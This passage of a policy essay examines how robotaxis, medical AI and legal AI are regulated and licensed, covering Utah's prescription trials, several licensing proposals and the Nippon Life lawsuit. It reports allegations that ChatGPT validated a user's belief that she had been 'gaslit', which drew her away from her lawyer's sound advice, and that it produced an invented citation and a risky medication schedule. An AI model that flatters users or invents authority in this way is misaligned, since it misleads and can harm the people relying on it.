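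A Minneapolis proposal would have required human "safety monitors", paid at least the minimum wage, in every driverless taxi (Rogelberg, 2026, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*). Its supporters on the city council cited safety and the threat to Uber and Lyft drivers' jobs (MPR News, 2026, *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions*). The council passed it on 1 October. Mayor Jacob Frey, who thought the rule made no sense, vetoed it (Longworth, 2026, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*). By 15 October, the council had tried and failed to override the veto (FOX 9, 2026, *Driverless rideshares*).

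The companies campaign too. Uber and Waymo spent more than $15 million lobbying New York state officials in the first half of 2026 (Jefferson, 2026, *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*). Most of that seems to have been about car insurance rather than self-driving cars, since an Uber-backed group seeking insurance changes reported $12.7 million. In September a new Waymo-backed group began arguing for self-driving cars in the state on grounds of road safety (Jefferson, 2026, *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*).

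Safety standards are not to blame for all of these delays. One way to tell whether they are is to ask whether a company could get the restriction lifted by producing better safety evidence. In London, where Wayve's cars still carry a licensed driver, the company could do so through Britain's new permit scheme. Britain also gave the risk of delay as one reason for not setting its standard higher. In Massachusetts, even a very low crash rate would not have eased drivers' fear of losing work.

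Minneapolis is harder to classify. None of the cities in Waymo's published safety record gets much snow, so the city council could reasonably ask for evidence from a Minnesota winter. A safety rule would require a human on board only until the company had that evidence, while a rule meant to protect jobs would have no reason to end. Lost income is a real harm, and a legislature is entitled to weigh it, but it should do so openly, because no safety evidence could satisfy a job-protection rule presented as a safety rule.

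Other delays have nothing to do with regulators. In RAND's scenario, people could buy a self-driving car in 2020, but in reality no manufacturer had one to sell. General Motors gave up on Cruise's robotaxis because of the time and money needed to expand the business and because of growing competition.

The political delays have probably caused few deaths so far. New York, Massachusetts and Minnesota together had 1,735 road deaths in 2025. If driverless cars did 1 per cent of the driving in those states and halved the death rate, they would save about nine people a year. Halving the rate may be too optimistic for Massachusetts, which has only 0.57 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.10 nationally. A car with half the national death rate would barely improve on the average driver there. In Mississippi, where the rate is 1.52, the same car would cut deaths by almost two-thirds. These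 comparisons are rough because a robotaxi's own death rate would also vary with the roads, but refusing a good system clearly leads to more avoidable deaths where people drive more dangerously.

### When the alternative is no professional

A passenger who can't get a robotaxi can usually find a human driver, but people who need a doctor or a lawyer often can't find one. The World Health Organization expects a global shortage of about 11 million health workers in 2030, mostly in poorer countries. In 2024 the Association of American Medical Colleges projected that the United States would be short up to 86,000 doctors by 2036.

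The gap in legal help is even wider. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help, or not enough, with 92 per cent of the civil legal problems that substantially affected them. They looked for legal help with only about a quarter of their problems. The organisations the Corporation funds turn away about half the requests they receive because they lack resources.

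For people who would otherwise get no help, an AI system should be compared with no help rather than with a competent professional. Suppose that out of 100 patients with some complaint, 90 choose the right course of action if they see a doctor, 80 if they use an AI system and 60 if they have neither. The system fails by the doctor's standard, but it adds 20 good decisions for every 100 users who would otherwise have had no help. It loses ten for every 100 who would otherwise have seen a doctor, so it does more good than harm as long as fewer than two-thirds of its users would have seen one.

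This argument works only if the system is better than what people would otherwise do, which is usually to search online, ask a relative or wait to see what happens. In the Oxford trial, people who used chatbots chose the right course of action no more often than people who used whatever they normally would. If the system in the example also scored 60, it would help nobody and would harm everyone who gave up a doctor's appointment for it. Trials with real users should therefore compare a system with what those people do now, not with an expert panel.

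Bad advice can also be worse than none. A tenant who ignores an eviction notice may still get a second letter or a call from a neighbour who knows about legal aid, but one who trusts a chatbot's wrong deadline may stop looking for help. Average results don't show these harms separately, so a regulator should count the people a system makes worse off as well as those it helps.

Second-rate care is an improvement for someone who has no doctor now, but critics may object that this approach gives poor people a worse service. Their objection is much stronger if a government uses the system as an excuse not to train or pay human professionals, because people would then lack a better alternative only because of that choice. A permit could guard against this by covering only places or services with a documented shortage, and by expiring after a few years. The regulator would then have to check whether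 people still had no better alternative. Utah is among the first places to test such limited permission, in a trial that lets an AI system renew some prescriptions.

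## Licensing proposals and trials for medical AI

Utah's permits for medical AI are small and temporary. Several groups want permanent licences, and most of their designs borrow from doctors' and nurses' licences. The groups start by objecting to the existing route for medical software, which is clearance as a device.

### What device clearance can't handle

The FDA modelled its reviews of medical software on its reviews of hardware such as glucose monitors and pacemakers. According to *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026), this approach works for a tool that reads CT scans because reviewers can measure its performance on a finite set of tasks. But a single generative model can interpret laboratory results, suggest doses and advise a patient on managing a disease.

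The amount of testing needed grows with the number of tasks and patient groups. By the rule of three, 300 cases without an error show that a tool's error rate on one task is probably no more than 1 in 100. A developer would need 60,000 cases to show the same for a model on each of 50 tasks in each of four patient groups, and users could still ask the model to do something else. The developer could seek clearance for just one task, but people could still use the model for the other 49.

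According to Bressman, the FDA had not authorised any generative model by April 2026. One reason is that the 21st Century Cures Act exempts some software that helps clinicians make decisions, and another is that companies work hard to keep their products outside the legal definition of a device.

A doctor's licence is based on the assumption that skill carries over from tested tasks to untested ones. The German exam results suggest that this assumption is less safe for AI models. An AI licence modelled on a doctor's would therefore need something to replace it, such as a longer trial period, a narrower scope or regular retesting.

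### A licence with a supervisor

Bressman and colleagues modelled their proposal on nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who often work under supervision or collaboration agreements. In 2025 they wrote that letting AI practise independently "may still be a stretch".

Their design has five stages, which Penn LDI compares with those of human licensing. The developer first shows that the system is competent at predefined tasks, in an equivalent of national board exams. The system then works under supervision in nationally accredited health systems with AI expertise, as a kind of residency. If it does well, it gets a licence that lists its approved functions, the patients it may serve and how independently it may act. For example, it might interpret chest X-rays on its own but need a doctor's approval before recommending treatment. Each hospital's AI committee then decides which licensed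 functions to allow there, and can switch the system off if it misses local targets. The developer reruns an updated set of tests every year and reports on the system's clinical performance.

The annual test goes beyond anything a doctor faces, but it is easy to justify, because models can retake exams so cheaply.

The plan for discipline is less convincing. Ideally a new federal board would run the whole scheme, but Bressman and colleagues suggest that existing bodies could share the work. The FDA would assess systems before release, which would spare developers from applying to 50 states. State medical boards would investigate complaints and could put a system on probation, require a software patch or revoke the licence. A public database would list every disciplined model. But these boards took serious action against fewer than one doctor in 1,000 each year. They would need technical staff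 and a greater willingness to act.

In the 2026 article, Bressman no longer considers passing a board-style exam a meaningful benchmark. Bressman wants developers to test before release for faults such as inventing facts, agreeing too readily with the user and responding unpredictably.

### Better than the median doctor

*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, published in JAMA in April 2026 by Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel, is more ambitious. It covers systems that plan and carry out tasks without human supervision. Bergman explained the framework's stages to Penn LDI using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors.

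The system would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three Steps of the USMLE, and on any relevant specialty exams. It would then work in the clinic while human clinicians reviewed its cases, and would get a licence only after performing adequately with a set number of patients. The licence would cover defined tasks in that setting. It might, for instance, let the system take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. The licence would need renewing every one or two years.

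A human only has to pass. By definition, half of all candidates score below the median on any one Step, and most of them still become doctors. Even fewer people beat the median on all three. If scores follow a bell curve and the correlation between any two Steps is ρ, the share who do so is

1/8 + 3 × arcsin(ρ) ÷ 4π

The share of doctors who would beat the median on all three exams is 12.5 per cent if the scores are unrelated, 28 per cent if the correlation is 0.6, and 50 per cent if anyone who beats one median beats them all. On any realistic correlation, most practising doctors would fail the exam requirement for AI. Step 1 has reported only a pass or a fail since 2022, so its organisers would also have to disclose the median before the requirement could be applied.

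This is strict for people, but it would keep out few of the leading models, so most of the protection has to come from the supervised stage.

The protection that stage gives depends on the number of patients. Suppose a system fails to recognise an emergency once in every 500 patients. Clinicians who reviewed 300 cases would have a 45 per cent chance of encountering at least one such failure, and they would need about 1,500 cases for a 95 per cent chance, assuming they noticed every failure they encountered. A licensing office that set the number at a few hundred would catch bad systems but often miss one with a rare and dangerous fault.

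Bergman argues that AI which only assists clinicians can't make up for the shortage of them, so some systems must work with little or no supervision. But if a clinician has to approve every prescription, a rural clinic without doctors still depends on a clinician elsewhere. The arrangement could still help a great deal, because a clinician who takes 20 minutes to see a patient but three minutes to check a recommendation could cover nearly seven times as many people. That gain depends on three minutes being long enough to spot a mistake.

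Bergman and coauthors want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees. Its certificates would bind the states, but the states would keep control over supervision, enforcement and scope of practice. A White House order in 2026 proposed voluntary reviews of the most powerful AI models before release. Bergman thinks reviewing models is the wrong approach for medicine, because the risk to patients depends on where and how a clinic uses a model.

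For the same reason, Bergman would have every health system test a tool on its own patients. The maker of the Epic Sepsis Model had reported good results for the tool, which warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. But when University of Michigan researchers checked it against their own hospital's records in 2021, they found it had missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

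### A state licence with a deadline

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, has written a model state bill that would license AI much faster. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions in 2026, but neither state passed one, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). The institute published version 2.1 on 25 September. ALEC, an organisation that circulates model laws among state legislators, has posted its *Clinical AI Services Act* as a draft for members to debate.

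The bill creates a new kind of healthcare provider, a company licensed to treat patients through AI. At the highest level of autonomy, its software could diagnose, treat and prescribe without a human checking each case. According to Nonalgorithmic's description of version 2.1, a new company gets a provisional licence for two years, then a full one if its performance at least matches that of "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state doesn't decide on an application within 90 days, the company automatically gets a provisional licence by swearing that it meets the requirements.

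Under version 2.0 of the Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act*, published in August 2026, that automatic licence lasts only 90 days or until the state makes a final decision, whichever comes first. The state also has 30 days to check that an application is complete before its 90-day deadline for a decision starts to run, and can add another 30 if the company's data collection needs a full ethical review. A missed deadline therefore can't give a company two years of practice, but it can allow a system to be used with patients before any official has judged it safe, whereas no state licenses a doctor because its medical board was slow.

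During the provisional period, the state may limit a company to certain places, conditions or numbers of patients. It may also require physicians to review a set number of cases before the software works alone. All of these limits are optional in the August version. A cautious official could use them to create something like Bergman's supervised stage, while another could let a fully autonomous system start work without any case review.

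The limits on location and patient numbers also have wide exceptions. A company could serve any consenting patient in the state who had a severe or chronic illness, lived in an area short of health workers, or couldn't get a timely appointment with a suitable clinician. The patient would need a referral or statement from a licensed physician, a requirement that makes little sense for people who can't see one.

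"Reasonably prudent" resembles the test that courts apply to doctors accused of negligence. Making it a condition of getting a license is stricter than what we ask of humans, because new doctors never have to prove that their patients do as well as a prudent colleague's. The standard can't be applied without numbers, which the August version leaves to a state official. The official may consider error rates, results for different groups of patients and real-world outcomes, or accept a certificate from an independent body.

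Any rule from that official that materially restricts what AI providers may do would need approval from two-thirds of an advisory board to take effect. In the August version, this also applies to benchmarks that create a significant new barrier to entering the market, so a demanding pass mark might need a two-thirds vote too. The governor appoints the board's nine members: four health professionals, one member of the public and four experts in fields such as technology, ethics or patient safety. A restriction needs six votes, so the four experts could block one even if the health professionals and the public member all supported it.

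The institute's reason is that existing professions may use safety rules to protect their incomes. Research on occupational licensing gives that worry some support. Nonalgorithmic replies that the bill's insurance mandates and two-thirds rule serve AI companies' economic interests just as plainly. The rule also requires officials to show substantial evidence of a risk to patients before they restrict anything. When a harm is rare, that evidence may not exist until many patients have suffered it.

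The institute also argues that patients will use AI whatever legislators do, so the only choice is whether that use is regulated. But its own bill leaves much of it unregulated. Software that gives patients information never needs a licence, and software that suggests diagnoses or treatments needs one only for critical or urgent conditions, so someone could still ask an unlicensed chatbot how to manage their diabetes.

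Federal law may be the bill's biggest obstacle. One class of licence covers services that don't rely on FDA clearance, on the theory that they count as the practice of medicine, which states regulate, rather than as devices, which the FDA regulates. But the bill doesn't authorise anything that federal law expressly prohibits. If the FDA decided that such a service was an unapproved device, a state licence would give the company little protection.

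### Permission for one function

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of American doctors, published its own framework on 13 October 2026. Its central principle, as Nonalgorithmic quotes it, is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". According to Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, the framework applies this principle through four questions, which cover what tasks an AI agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for what it does.

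A footnote in the framework says "licensure" means authorisation to work in a defined clinical capacity, "not licensure to practice medicine". According to Nonalgorithmic, the AMA would license a function, whereas the Cicero Institute would license AI as a provider.

The Cicero bill and the AMA's proposal are closer on scope than those labels suggest. Under the August version of the bill, an AI provider may do only what its software's validated specifications and intended use cover. Under either scheme, a company that had validated a system for adjusting blood pressure medicine couldn't use it to treat depression. The schemes differ more in legal status. The Cicero bill would give the company a provider's relationship with the patient, a way to be paid by insurers and, at the higher levels of autonomy, the power to order tests and prescribe most drugs. The AMA would give the system permission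 to do a job within a service for which doctors, hospitals and developers share responsibility.

Under existing AMA policy, a qualified human should, with few exceptions, be able to intervene in medical decisions or override the AI. The policy defines a qualified human as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. The greater the potential harm, the earlier in the patient's care the physician should step in. This policy appears in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), a resolution put to one of the AMA's sections in March. The resolution would go further, with model laws to stop AI from replacing physicians in prescribing and to prevent the federation of state medical boards from enabling independent licences for AI. The headline "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI" appears on an AMA article about a newer policy.

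Doctors have an obvious interest in that answer. But there is a good reason to authorise one function at a time, whoever benefits, because a model's performance on one task is weaker evidence of how it will do on others than a person's would be. Requiring a physician in every case is harder to defend, because it could leave districts that have no physician without the service.

### Utah's prescription trials

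Utah began testing these ideas in January 2026, before any of that year's frameworks appeared, when it let a company called Doctronic renew prescriptions through a chatbot. Normally only licensed professionals may prescribe, but Utah's "regulatory sandbox" lets officials waive laws for promising AI products. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the chatbot asks patients about their medicine and medical history and checks a national pharmacy database. It then either renews the prescription or passes the request to a human doctor.

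Under the trial's plan, doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and the software could then handle that class alone. Counting each class separately is sensible, since a mistake with a blood thinner can be far more dangerous than one with an allergy tablet. But 250 renewals without a serious error would show only that the rate of serious errors is probably below 1.2 per cent, which could still leave many patients at risk if the medicine is common.

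The main published evidence about Doctronic's software comes from the company's own researchers and predates the trial. They reported in 2025 that, in 500 urgent care consultations, the software's leading diagnosis matched the human clinician's in 81 per cent of cases and its treatment plan was consistent with the clinician's in 99.2 per cent. These results are encouraging, but they measure agreement with clinicians, not whether patients got better. They also concern people with new complaints, whereas the danger in renewing a prescription is that a medicine which used to suit the patient no longer does, perhaps because of a change that only a blood test would show.

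Utah's medical licensing board, which had not expected the January launch, raised a similar objection. In April it recommended suspending the trial pending further discussion, arguing that a renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient. The state refused. The objection is strongest for medicines that need regular monitoring, and weaker where a busy doctor would have renewed the prescription after glancing at the notes. A fair trial would compare the chatbot with what such a doctor actually does.

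Bressman objects that companies in Utah choose their own benchmarks, persuade officials that these are good enough, and start work while promising to study the results later. Bressman also questions the trial's legal basis. Under FDA guidance, software that prescribes this way is a device, but the agency had not commented publicly by April. Utah and Doctronic say that prescribing belongs to the practice of medicine, which states regulate. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI systems prescribe with state approval, and Bressman takes the bill as a sign that current law may not allow them to.

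A licensed practitioner was still authorising every request ten months after the trial's launch, despite headlines about prescribing without a doctor. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reported on 4 November that the trial was still in this first phase. So far it has tested the AI only as an assistant, so any results from this phase will partly reflect the practitioners' judgement. Neither Utah nor Doctronic appears to have published figures on patient outcomes.

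In October Utah announced a second trial, which goes further because the software makes the diagnosis. According to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026), the trial lasts one year and covers only mild to moderate acne. Patients scan their faces with Nolla Health's app, which costs $4.99 a month, and fill in a medical history. The software identifies the problem, scores its severity and recommends one of eight approved topical treatments.

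Doctors review the first 100 prescriptions before the pharmacy receives them. The software sends the next 400 directly to the pharmacy, and a doctor reviews them weekly. After that, a doctor reviews at least 10 per cent of prescriptions once a month.

These stages would catch common errors but could miss rare ones. If one prescription in 100 were seriously wrong, there would be a 37 per cent chance of finding no such error in the first 100, but less than a 1 per cent chance of finding none in all 500. If the rate were one in 1,000, the chance of finding none in the 500 would be 61 per cent. In the last stage, if five out of 1,000 prescriptions a month were seriously wrong, a reviewer checking a random tenth would have a 59 per cent chance of missing all five in a given month, but a 79 per cent chance of seeing at least one over three such months.

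This review schedule is probably enough for acne creams. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, says their side effects are limited to irritation or dryness where the patient applies them. The app might still mistake another skin condition for acne, but the patient would usually have time to notice that the cream wasn't working. The same schedule would not be nearly enough for heart medicines, because one error among those 1,000 prescriptions could kill someone before the monthly review.

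### Which designs follow the human path

| Design | Pass mark | Who reviews the work | Scope | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's licence | A pass on all three USMLE Steps | Residency supervisors, then mainly hospitals | Medicine in general | Renewal, usually without a test |
| Bressman and colleagues | Tests of predefined competencies | Supervising clinicians and hospital committees | Listed functions and patients | Annual retest |
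| Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel | At or above the human median on all three Steps | Clinicians in the supervised stage, then continuing monitoring | Defined tasks in one setting | One or two years |
| Cicero Institute | A reasonably prudent provider | Physicians, if the state requires it | Uses the company has validated | Two years provisional, then annual performance reports |
| AMA | Evidence for each function | A physician, with few exceptions | A defined clinical function | Lasts while performance holds up |
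| Utah, Doctronic | Staged review | A licensed practitioner, for every request so far | Renewing existing prescriptions | Temporary trial |
| Utah, Nolla Health | Staged review | A doctor, for a shrinking share of prescriptions | Eight treatments for acne | One year |

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel follow the doctor's path most closely, with an exam, then supervised work, then a licence. They go beyond it on the pass mark, the scope and the expiry date. Bressman and colleagues copy the supervised professions and add an annual test. The AMA's design is closer to the privileges hospitals give doctors for particular procedures than to a medical licence. The Cicero bill can require less of AI at the start than is required of doctors, since it doesn't insist on an exam or a supervised period, but it requires more later, because doctors don't have to send the state an annual performance report.

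A narrow scope is the best justified of the extra demands. Hospitals limit what each doctor may do in practice, but no hospital oversees an app that treats people at home, so the licence itself has to set the limits. An expiry date is also worth having because it forces the company to produce new evidence. Without one, the regulator would have to find a reason to act. Requiring a median exam score protects patients much less. A licensing office would protect them better by dropping that requirement and stating how many supervised cases a system must complete, which errors would end the trial, and how much stricter these requirements become for more dangerous tasks.

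Tanner quotes Brian Anderson, head of the industry group Coalition for Health AI, asking whether a tool that detects sepsis would be good enough at 95 per cent accuracy, or 80, or 70. "We don't know the answer," Anderson said. State legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in healthcare in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law by the end of July. Anderson warns that if every state sets its own requirements, companies may decide that small states are "not worth it".

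The Cicero bill would have states recognise one another's licences. A company with an unrestricted licence elsewhere could skip the provisional period, unless officials found that the other state protected patients materially less well. This would give companies a reason to apply first in the state whose requirements were easiest to meet. Bergman's division of labour between a national body and individual clinics seems better. The national body can test the software's medical knowledge because the software is the same in every state, but each clinic must check whether it works there because patients and available doctors differ.

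## Permission for AI to do legal work

A company with a medical AI system can apply to the FDA, or to Utah for a waiver, but one with legal software usually has nowhere to apply. Most American states ban the unauthorised practice of law, under rules that courts and legislators wrote with people in mind.

### What the ban covers

Suppose a landlord sues to evict a tenant in California. The court's website may state that tenants in this position have ten court days to respond, which is legal information. Working out this tenant's deadline from the day the papers arrived, and telling them that the broken heating is a defence worth raising, is probably legal advice. In the United States, giving legal advice ordinarily requires a licence. *Beginners Guide AI* describes a survey whose participants were told that advice means "applying law to facts" but that there was no bright line.

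In 2003, an American Bar Association task force concluded that it couldn't define the practice of law and left the job to the states, according to *Certifying Legal AI Assistants for Unrepresented Litigants* (Bonardi and Branting, 2024). In the United Kingdom, by contrast, the law doesn't reserve legal advice for lawyers, though it does reserve some other work, such as conducting litigation.

State supreme courts have the final say over the American ban, but they nearly always delegate enforcement to bar committees, disciplinary agencies or prosecutors. Most states treat a breach as both a civil and a criminal matter. In *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies*, Bednarz, Byram and colleagues (2026) add that enforcement is rare and often starts with a report from a lawyer rather than a dissatisfied client.

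The ban on unlicensed legal work depends on who does the work, not how well they do it. People may represent themselves, but an unlicensed person who advises others breaks the rule however good the advice is. An AI system that outscored every candidate on the bar exam would still have no licence, because only a person can complete the rest of the licensing process. Its maker couldn't get one instead. Illinois, for example, has forbidden corporations to provide legal services since 1917.

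### A law firm built around software

England has avoided this problem by licensing the firm. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, whose software helps businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. Approval took eight months, according to the Law Gazette.

The software may not propose case law, because language models are prone to inventing it, and it needs the client's approval before each step. The firm must carry insurance and had to supervise claims more closely during the launch. Named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces. The SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* lists Philip Young as head of both legal practice and finance.

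This arrangement keeps the human licence and lets software work under it. It suits debt claims, which tend to follow a set pattern. But the SRA's announcement gives no error rate that the software had to meet, and one solicitor can't read every letter if the firm grows large. Garfield serves creditors, so debtors get no help from it.

### Trials in Utah and Arizona

Utah and Arizona have both loosened their rules on legal services. Stanford Law School's *Regulatory Innovation at the Crossroads* (2025) explains that Arizona dropped its restrictions on who may own a law firm or share lawyers' fees. Utah created a legal sandbox, separate from the one for AI prescriptions, and also waives the ban on unauthorised practice for the companies it admits. Only Utah's programme could therefore let software give legal advice without a lawyer.

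IAALS's *Utah Sandbox Evaluation* counts only 14 complaints in more than 76,000 services up to January 2024. Nine of them, or about one for every 8,400 services, involved a defined harm to the client. Three audits found the services at least satisfactory.

That is encouraging, but clients often can't tell when they have had bad advice. If only one harmed client in 100 complained, nine complaints would represent 900 harmed clients, or 1.2 per cent of services. IAALS, a legal research institute at the University of Denver, is also not a neutral judge, because Utah based the sandbox largely on a model IAALS published in 2019.

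The figures are even weaker evidence about AI, because most of the services still involved lawyers. Legal Tech News' *5 Years Into Legal Regulatory Reforms in Arizona and Utah* (2025) also reported that companies in both states had been slow to adopt new technology. Utah has since made its trial much smaller. Engstrom, Knowlton and Ricca (2025), in *Legal Innovation After Reform*, found that it had fallen from 39 participants to 11 since 2022, while Arizona's programme had grown from 19 firms to 136. They judged harm to consumers minimal in both states, but a later article carried by Xira describes newer findings about Arizona as sharply different.

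### Promises not to prosecute

Colorado's attorney regulator took a simpler approach in September 2025, announcing that it would ordinarily not take action against certain unlicensed legal tools. A tool that meets the conditions is covered without an application. Bednarz and colleagues describe the policy as the first general one of its kind and want other states to copy it.

They list four minimum conditions for such a policy, and Colorado's policy reflects all four. The provider must make clear that the advice doesn't come from a lawyer, explain how it handles private information, get the user's informed consent and limit what the tool does. None of these conditions tests whether the advice is correct. The policy also leaves the law unchanged, so a later regulator could reverse it and a private party could still sue. The regulator doesn't collect data on outcomes, which makes it hard to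 learn from the experiment.

### Certifying one task at a time

Bonardi and Branting's proposal does include a test of accuracy. They surveyed the rules in the European Union and 12 countries, including those of every American state, then proposed exempting certified AI assistants from the ban when they help people without lawyers. An assistant would earn certification separately for each capability by scoring above a threshold on a public set of test questions. The regulator, or an outside body it appointed, would set the threshold.

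Some state courts already certify people who aren't lawyers to provide particular legal services, a practice Green and Murphy examine in *Replacing This Old House*. Seven states had authorised such providers by September 2026, according to Bednarz and colleagues. Certifying one capability at a time suits legal software for the same reason it suits medical AI.

The proposal's weakness is its reliance on a public test. Bonardi and Branting acknowledge that models may have seen the questions in training, and that the scheme would need a large number of question sets. A regulator could keep some questions secret, as Germany does with its medical exams, but it would still have to test the assistant with real users, as the Oxford trial did with medical chatbots.

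### Bills and lawsuits against AI advice

Some legislators want stricter rules. New York's Senate Bill 7263 would let users sue over certain chatbot advice. *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (Yolin, 2026) reported in March that the bill would forbid operators to let a chatbot give "substantive" advice that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it. The ban covered law, medicine and many other professions.

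Gonzalez (2026), the bill's sponsor, presents it in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* as a measure against impersonation. Posing as a doctor is a crime, and Gonzalez wants the same standard to apply to a chatbot that claims to have a licence. But the March version went much further. An operator could be sued even if its chatbot never claimed to be a lawyer, and notifying users that they were talking to a machine would not have been a defence.

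A committee of the New York State Bar Association supported the bill in *Memorandum in Support* (2026) but wanted legislators to start with the professions where bad advice is most dangerous, noting that the bill covered even interior design. Senators amended the bill in May and sent it to the Rules Committee on 5 June, and LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) lists no further action. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass by the end of the year.

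The laws that have passed are narrower. Since July 2026, Tennessee has prohibited AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Illinois and Nevada restricted AI in mental health services in 2025. A ban on falsely claiming a licence is easy to defend because it protects people from deception without depriving them of advice.

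The main court case began in March 2026, when the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI, alleging interference with a contract, unlicensed practice of law and abuse of process (Nippon Life, 2026). A woman had settled a disability claim, and her lawyer told her that she couldn't reopen it. According to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026), Nippon alleges that ChatGPT agreed she had been "gaslit", after which she dismissed her lawyer and used the chatbot to produce more than 60 filings, one of which contained an invented citation. The insurer wants $10.3 million, according to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*.

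OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the case. It argues that ChatGPT is a tool that helps people represent themselves, and that software can't have the knowledge or intent that some of the claims require. Kalish thinks these arguments conflict, but they are compatible, since a law library is also useful and has no intent. However, a library doesn't read a client's letters and draft a motion in reply, which is harder for OpenAI to answer. In an earlier case about document software, a judge wrote that using a program "does not change the essence of the transaction", according to Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use*.

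The case was still pending on 9 October. Even a ruling for OpenAI might settle little, because Nippon sued under Illinois's older statute on unlicensed individuals, and Kalish considers the 1917 statute on corporations the more obvious fit. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a similar claim about medicine. The parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California in 2026, alleging that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine when it designed a schedule for reducing her medication.

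### How good the work is

AI tools matched or beat lawyers on some written tasks in 2025. In February, the testing company Vals AI compared several legal AI tools with a group of lawyers on seven kinds of work. The best tools did better at tasks such as answering questions about documents and extracting data from them, while the lawyers did better at marking up contracts and researching company filings. In a second test in October, four AI products scored between 74 and 78 per cent overall on legal research questions, and the lawyers scored 69. Companies chose whether to enter, so weak products may have stayed out, but today's models are considerably stronger.

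Those tests used questions written by professionals, and results can be much worse with the public. Bednarz and colleagues report that a family law chatbot which couldn't see the facts of a user's case was right only 60 per cent of the time, too unreliable for a court to release. The Los Angeles Superior Court had more success with a traffic ticket tool, whose use more than tripled after the court redesigned it to look up each driver's ticket and offer options that fitted. The redesign made the tool more useful by moving it closer to applying law to facts, which the ban reserves for lawyers.

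False citations are the best-documented failure. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented. By late 2025, the researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about such filings, listed in the Rhode Center's *A2J Briefing* (2025), contained several hundred decisions, more of them involving self-represented people than lawyers. Most federal cases have lawyers on both sides, so self-represented people probably file false citations at a higher rate.

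The database can't be used to calculate that rate, because it includes only false citations that somebody noticed and a court wrote about, and it doesn't count accurate AI-assisted filings. There are many AI-assisted filings. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18 per cent of self-represented people's filings, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT's release.

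A licence gives a court someone to discipline for citing invented cases, though it evidently doesn't stop lawyers from doing so. Software can easily catch this error by looking up each case before anyone files the document. It is harder to catch a wrong description of a real case.

### Clients' safety or lawyers' income

The ban began partly as protection for clients. In 1841, Illinois's supreme court rejected a brief signed by an unlicensed agent, explaining that the law guarded clients against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Chatbots can pose the same danger. If Nippon's account is true, the woman had received sound advice from a lawyer and gave it up for a chatbot's encouragement. The insurer, which had never chosen to use ChatGPT, also had to pay to answer the filings.

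The evidence that the ban protects lawyers' incomes is stronger. Bednarz and colleagues cite research by Nora Freeman Engstrom and James Stone on American motoring clubs, which once handled tens of thousands of legal claims a year for their members. Bar associations drove the clubs out of this work during the Depression, without documented evidence that the clubs had harmed anyone. Lawyers still prompt much of the ban's enforcement.

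The ban also does a poor job of separating good advice from bad. Companies that build legal tools limit what the tools can do for fear of prosecution, according to Bednarz and colleagues, while millions of people put the same questions to general chatbots. So the ban deters a cautious non-profit more than it deters a large AI company. A rule meant to protect clients would regulate a tool's accuracy and scope. But supporters of looser rules don't have enough evidence, because Utah's complaint data mostly concern services that involve lawyers.

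### A tenant without a lawyer

The California tenant can't afford a lawyer, and legal aid has no room. To respond properly, the tenant has to get the deadline, the form and the defence right. Assume that 40 out of 100 such tenants manage this alone, and that a tool's errors on the three answers are independent. Both assumptions are invented. If the tool gets each answer right with probability a, and the tenants follow it, the share who respond properly is a³.

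| Accuracy on each answer | Tenants out of 100 who respond properly |
|---|---|
| No tool | 40 |
| 60% (like the family law chatbot) | 22 |
| 74% | about 40 |
| 95% | 86 |
| 99% (a good lawyer, say) | 97 |

A tool that is right 60 per cent of the time leaves these tenants worse off than having no tool, so a regulator should not permit it. With a tool that is right 95 per cent of the time, 46 more tenants in every 100 respond properly than with no tool. About 51 gain, while about six who would have managed alone go wrong because they trusted the tool. If the regulator required 99 per cent because a lawyer achieves it, these tenants, who have no lawyer, would lose that benefit.

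The right threshold for these tenants is above 74 per cent, probably well above, because some will misunderstand correct advice and a few might otherwise have found a lawyer. The regulator could set a higher threshold for the deadline than for the other two answers, because a tenant who misses it can lose the case without a hearing. The regulator should also require the tool to refer tenants to legal aid when their papers are unclear.

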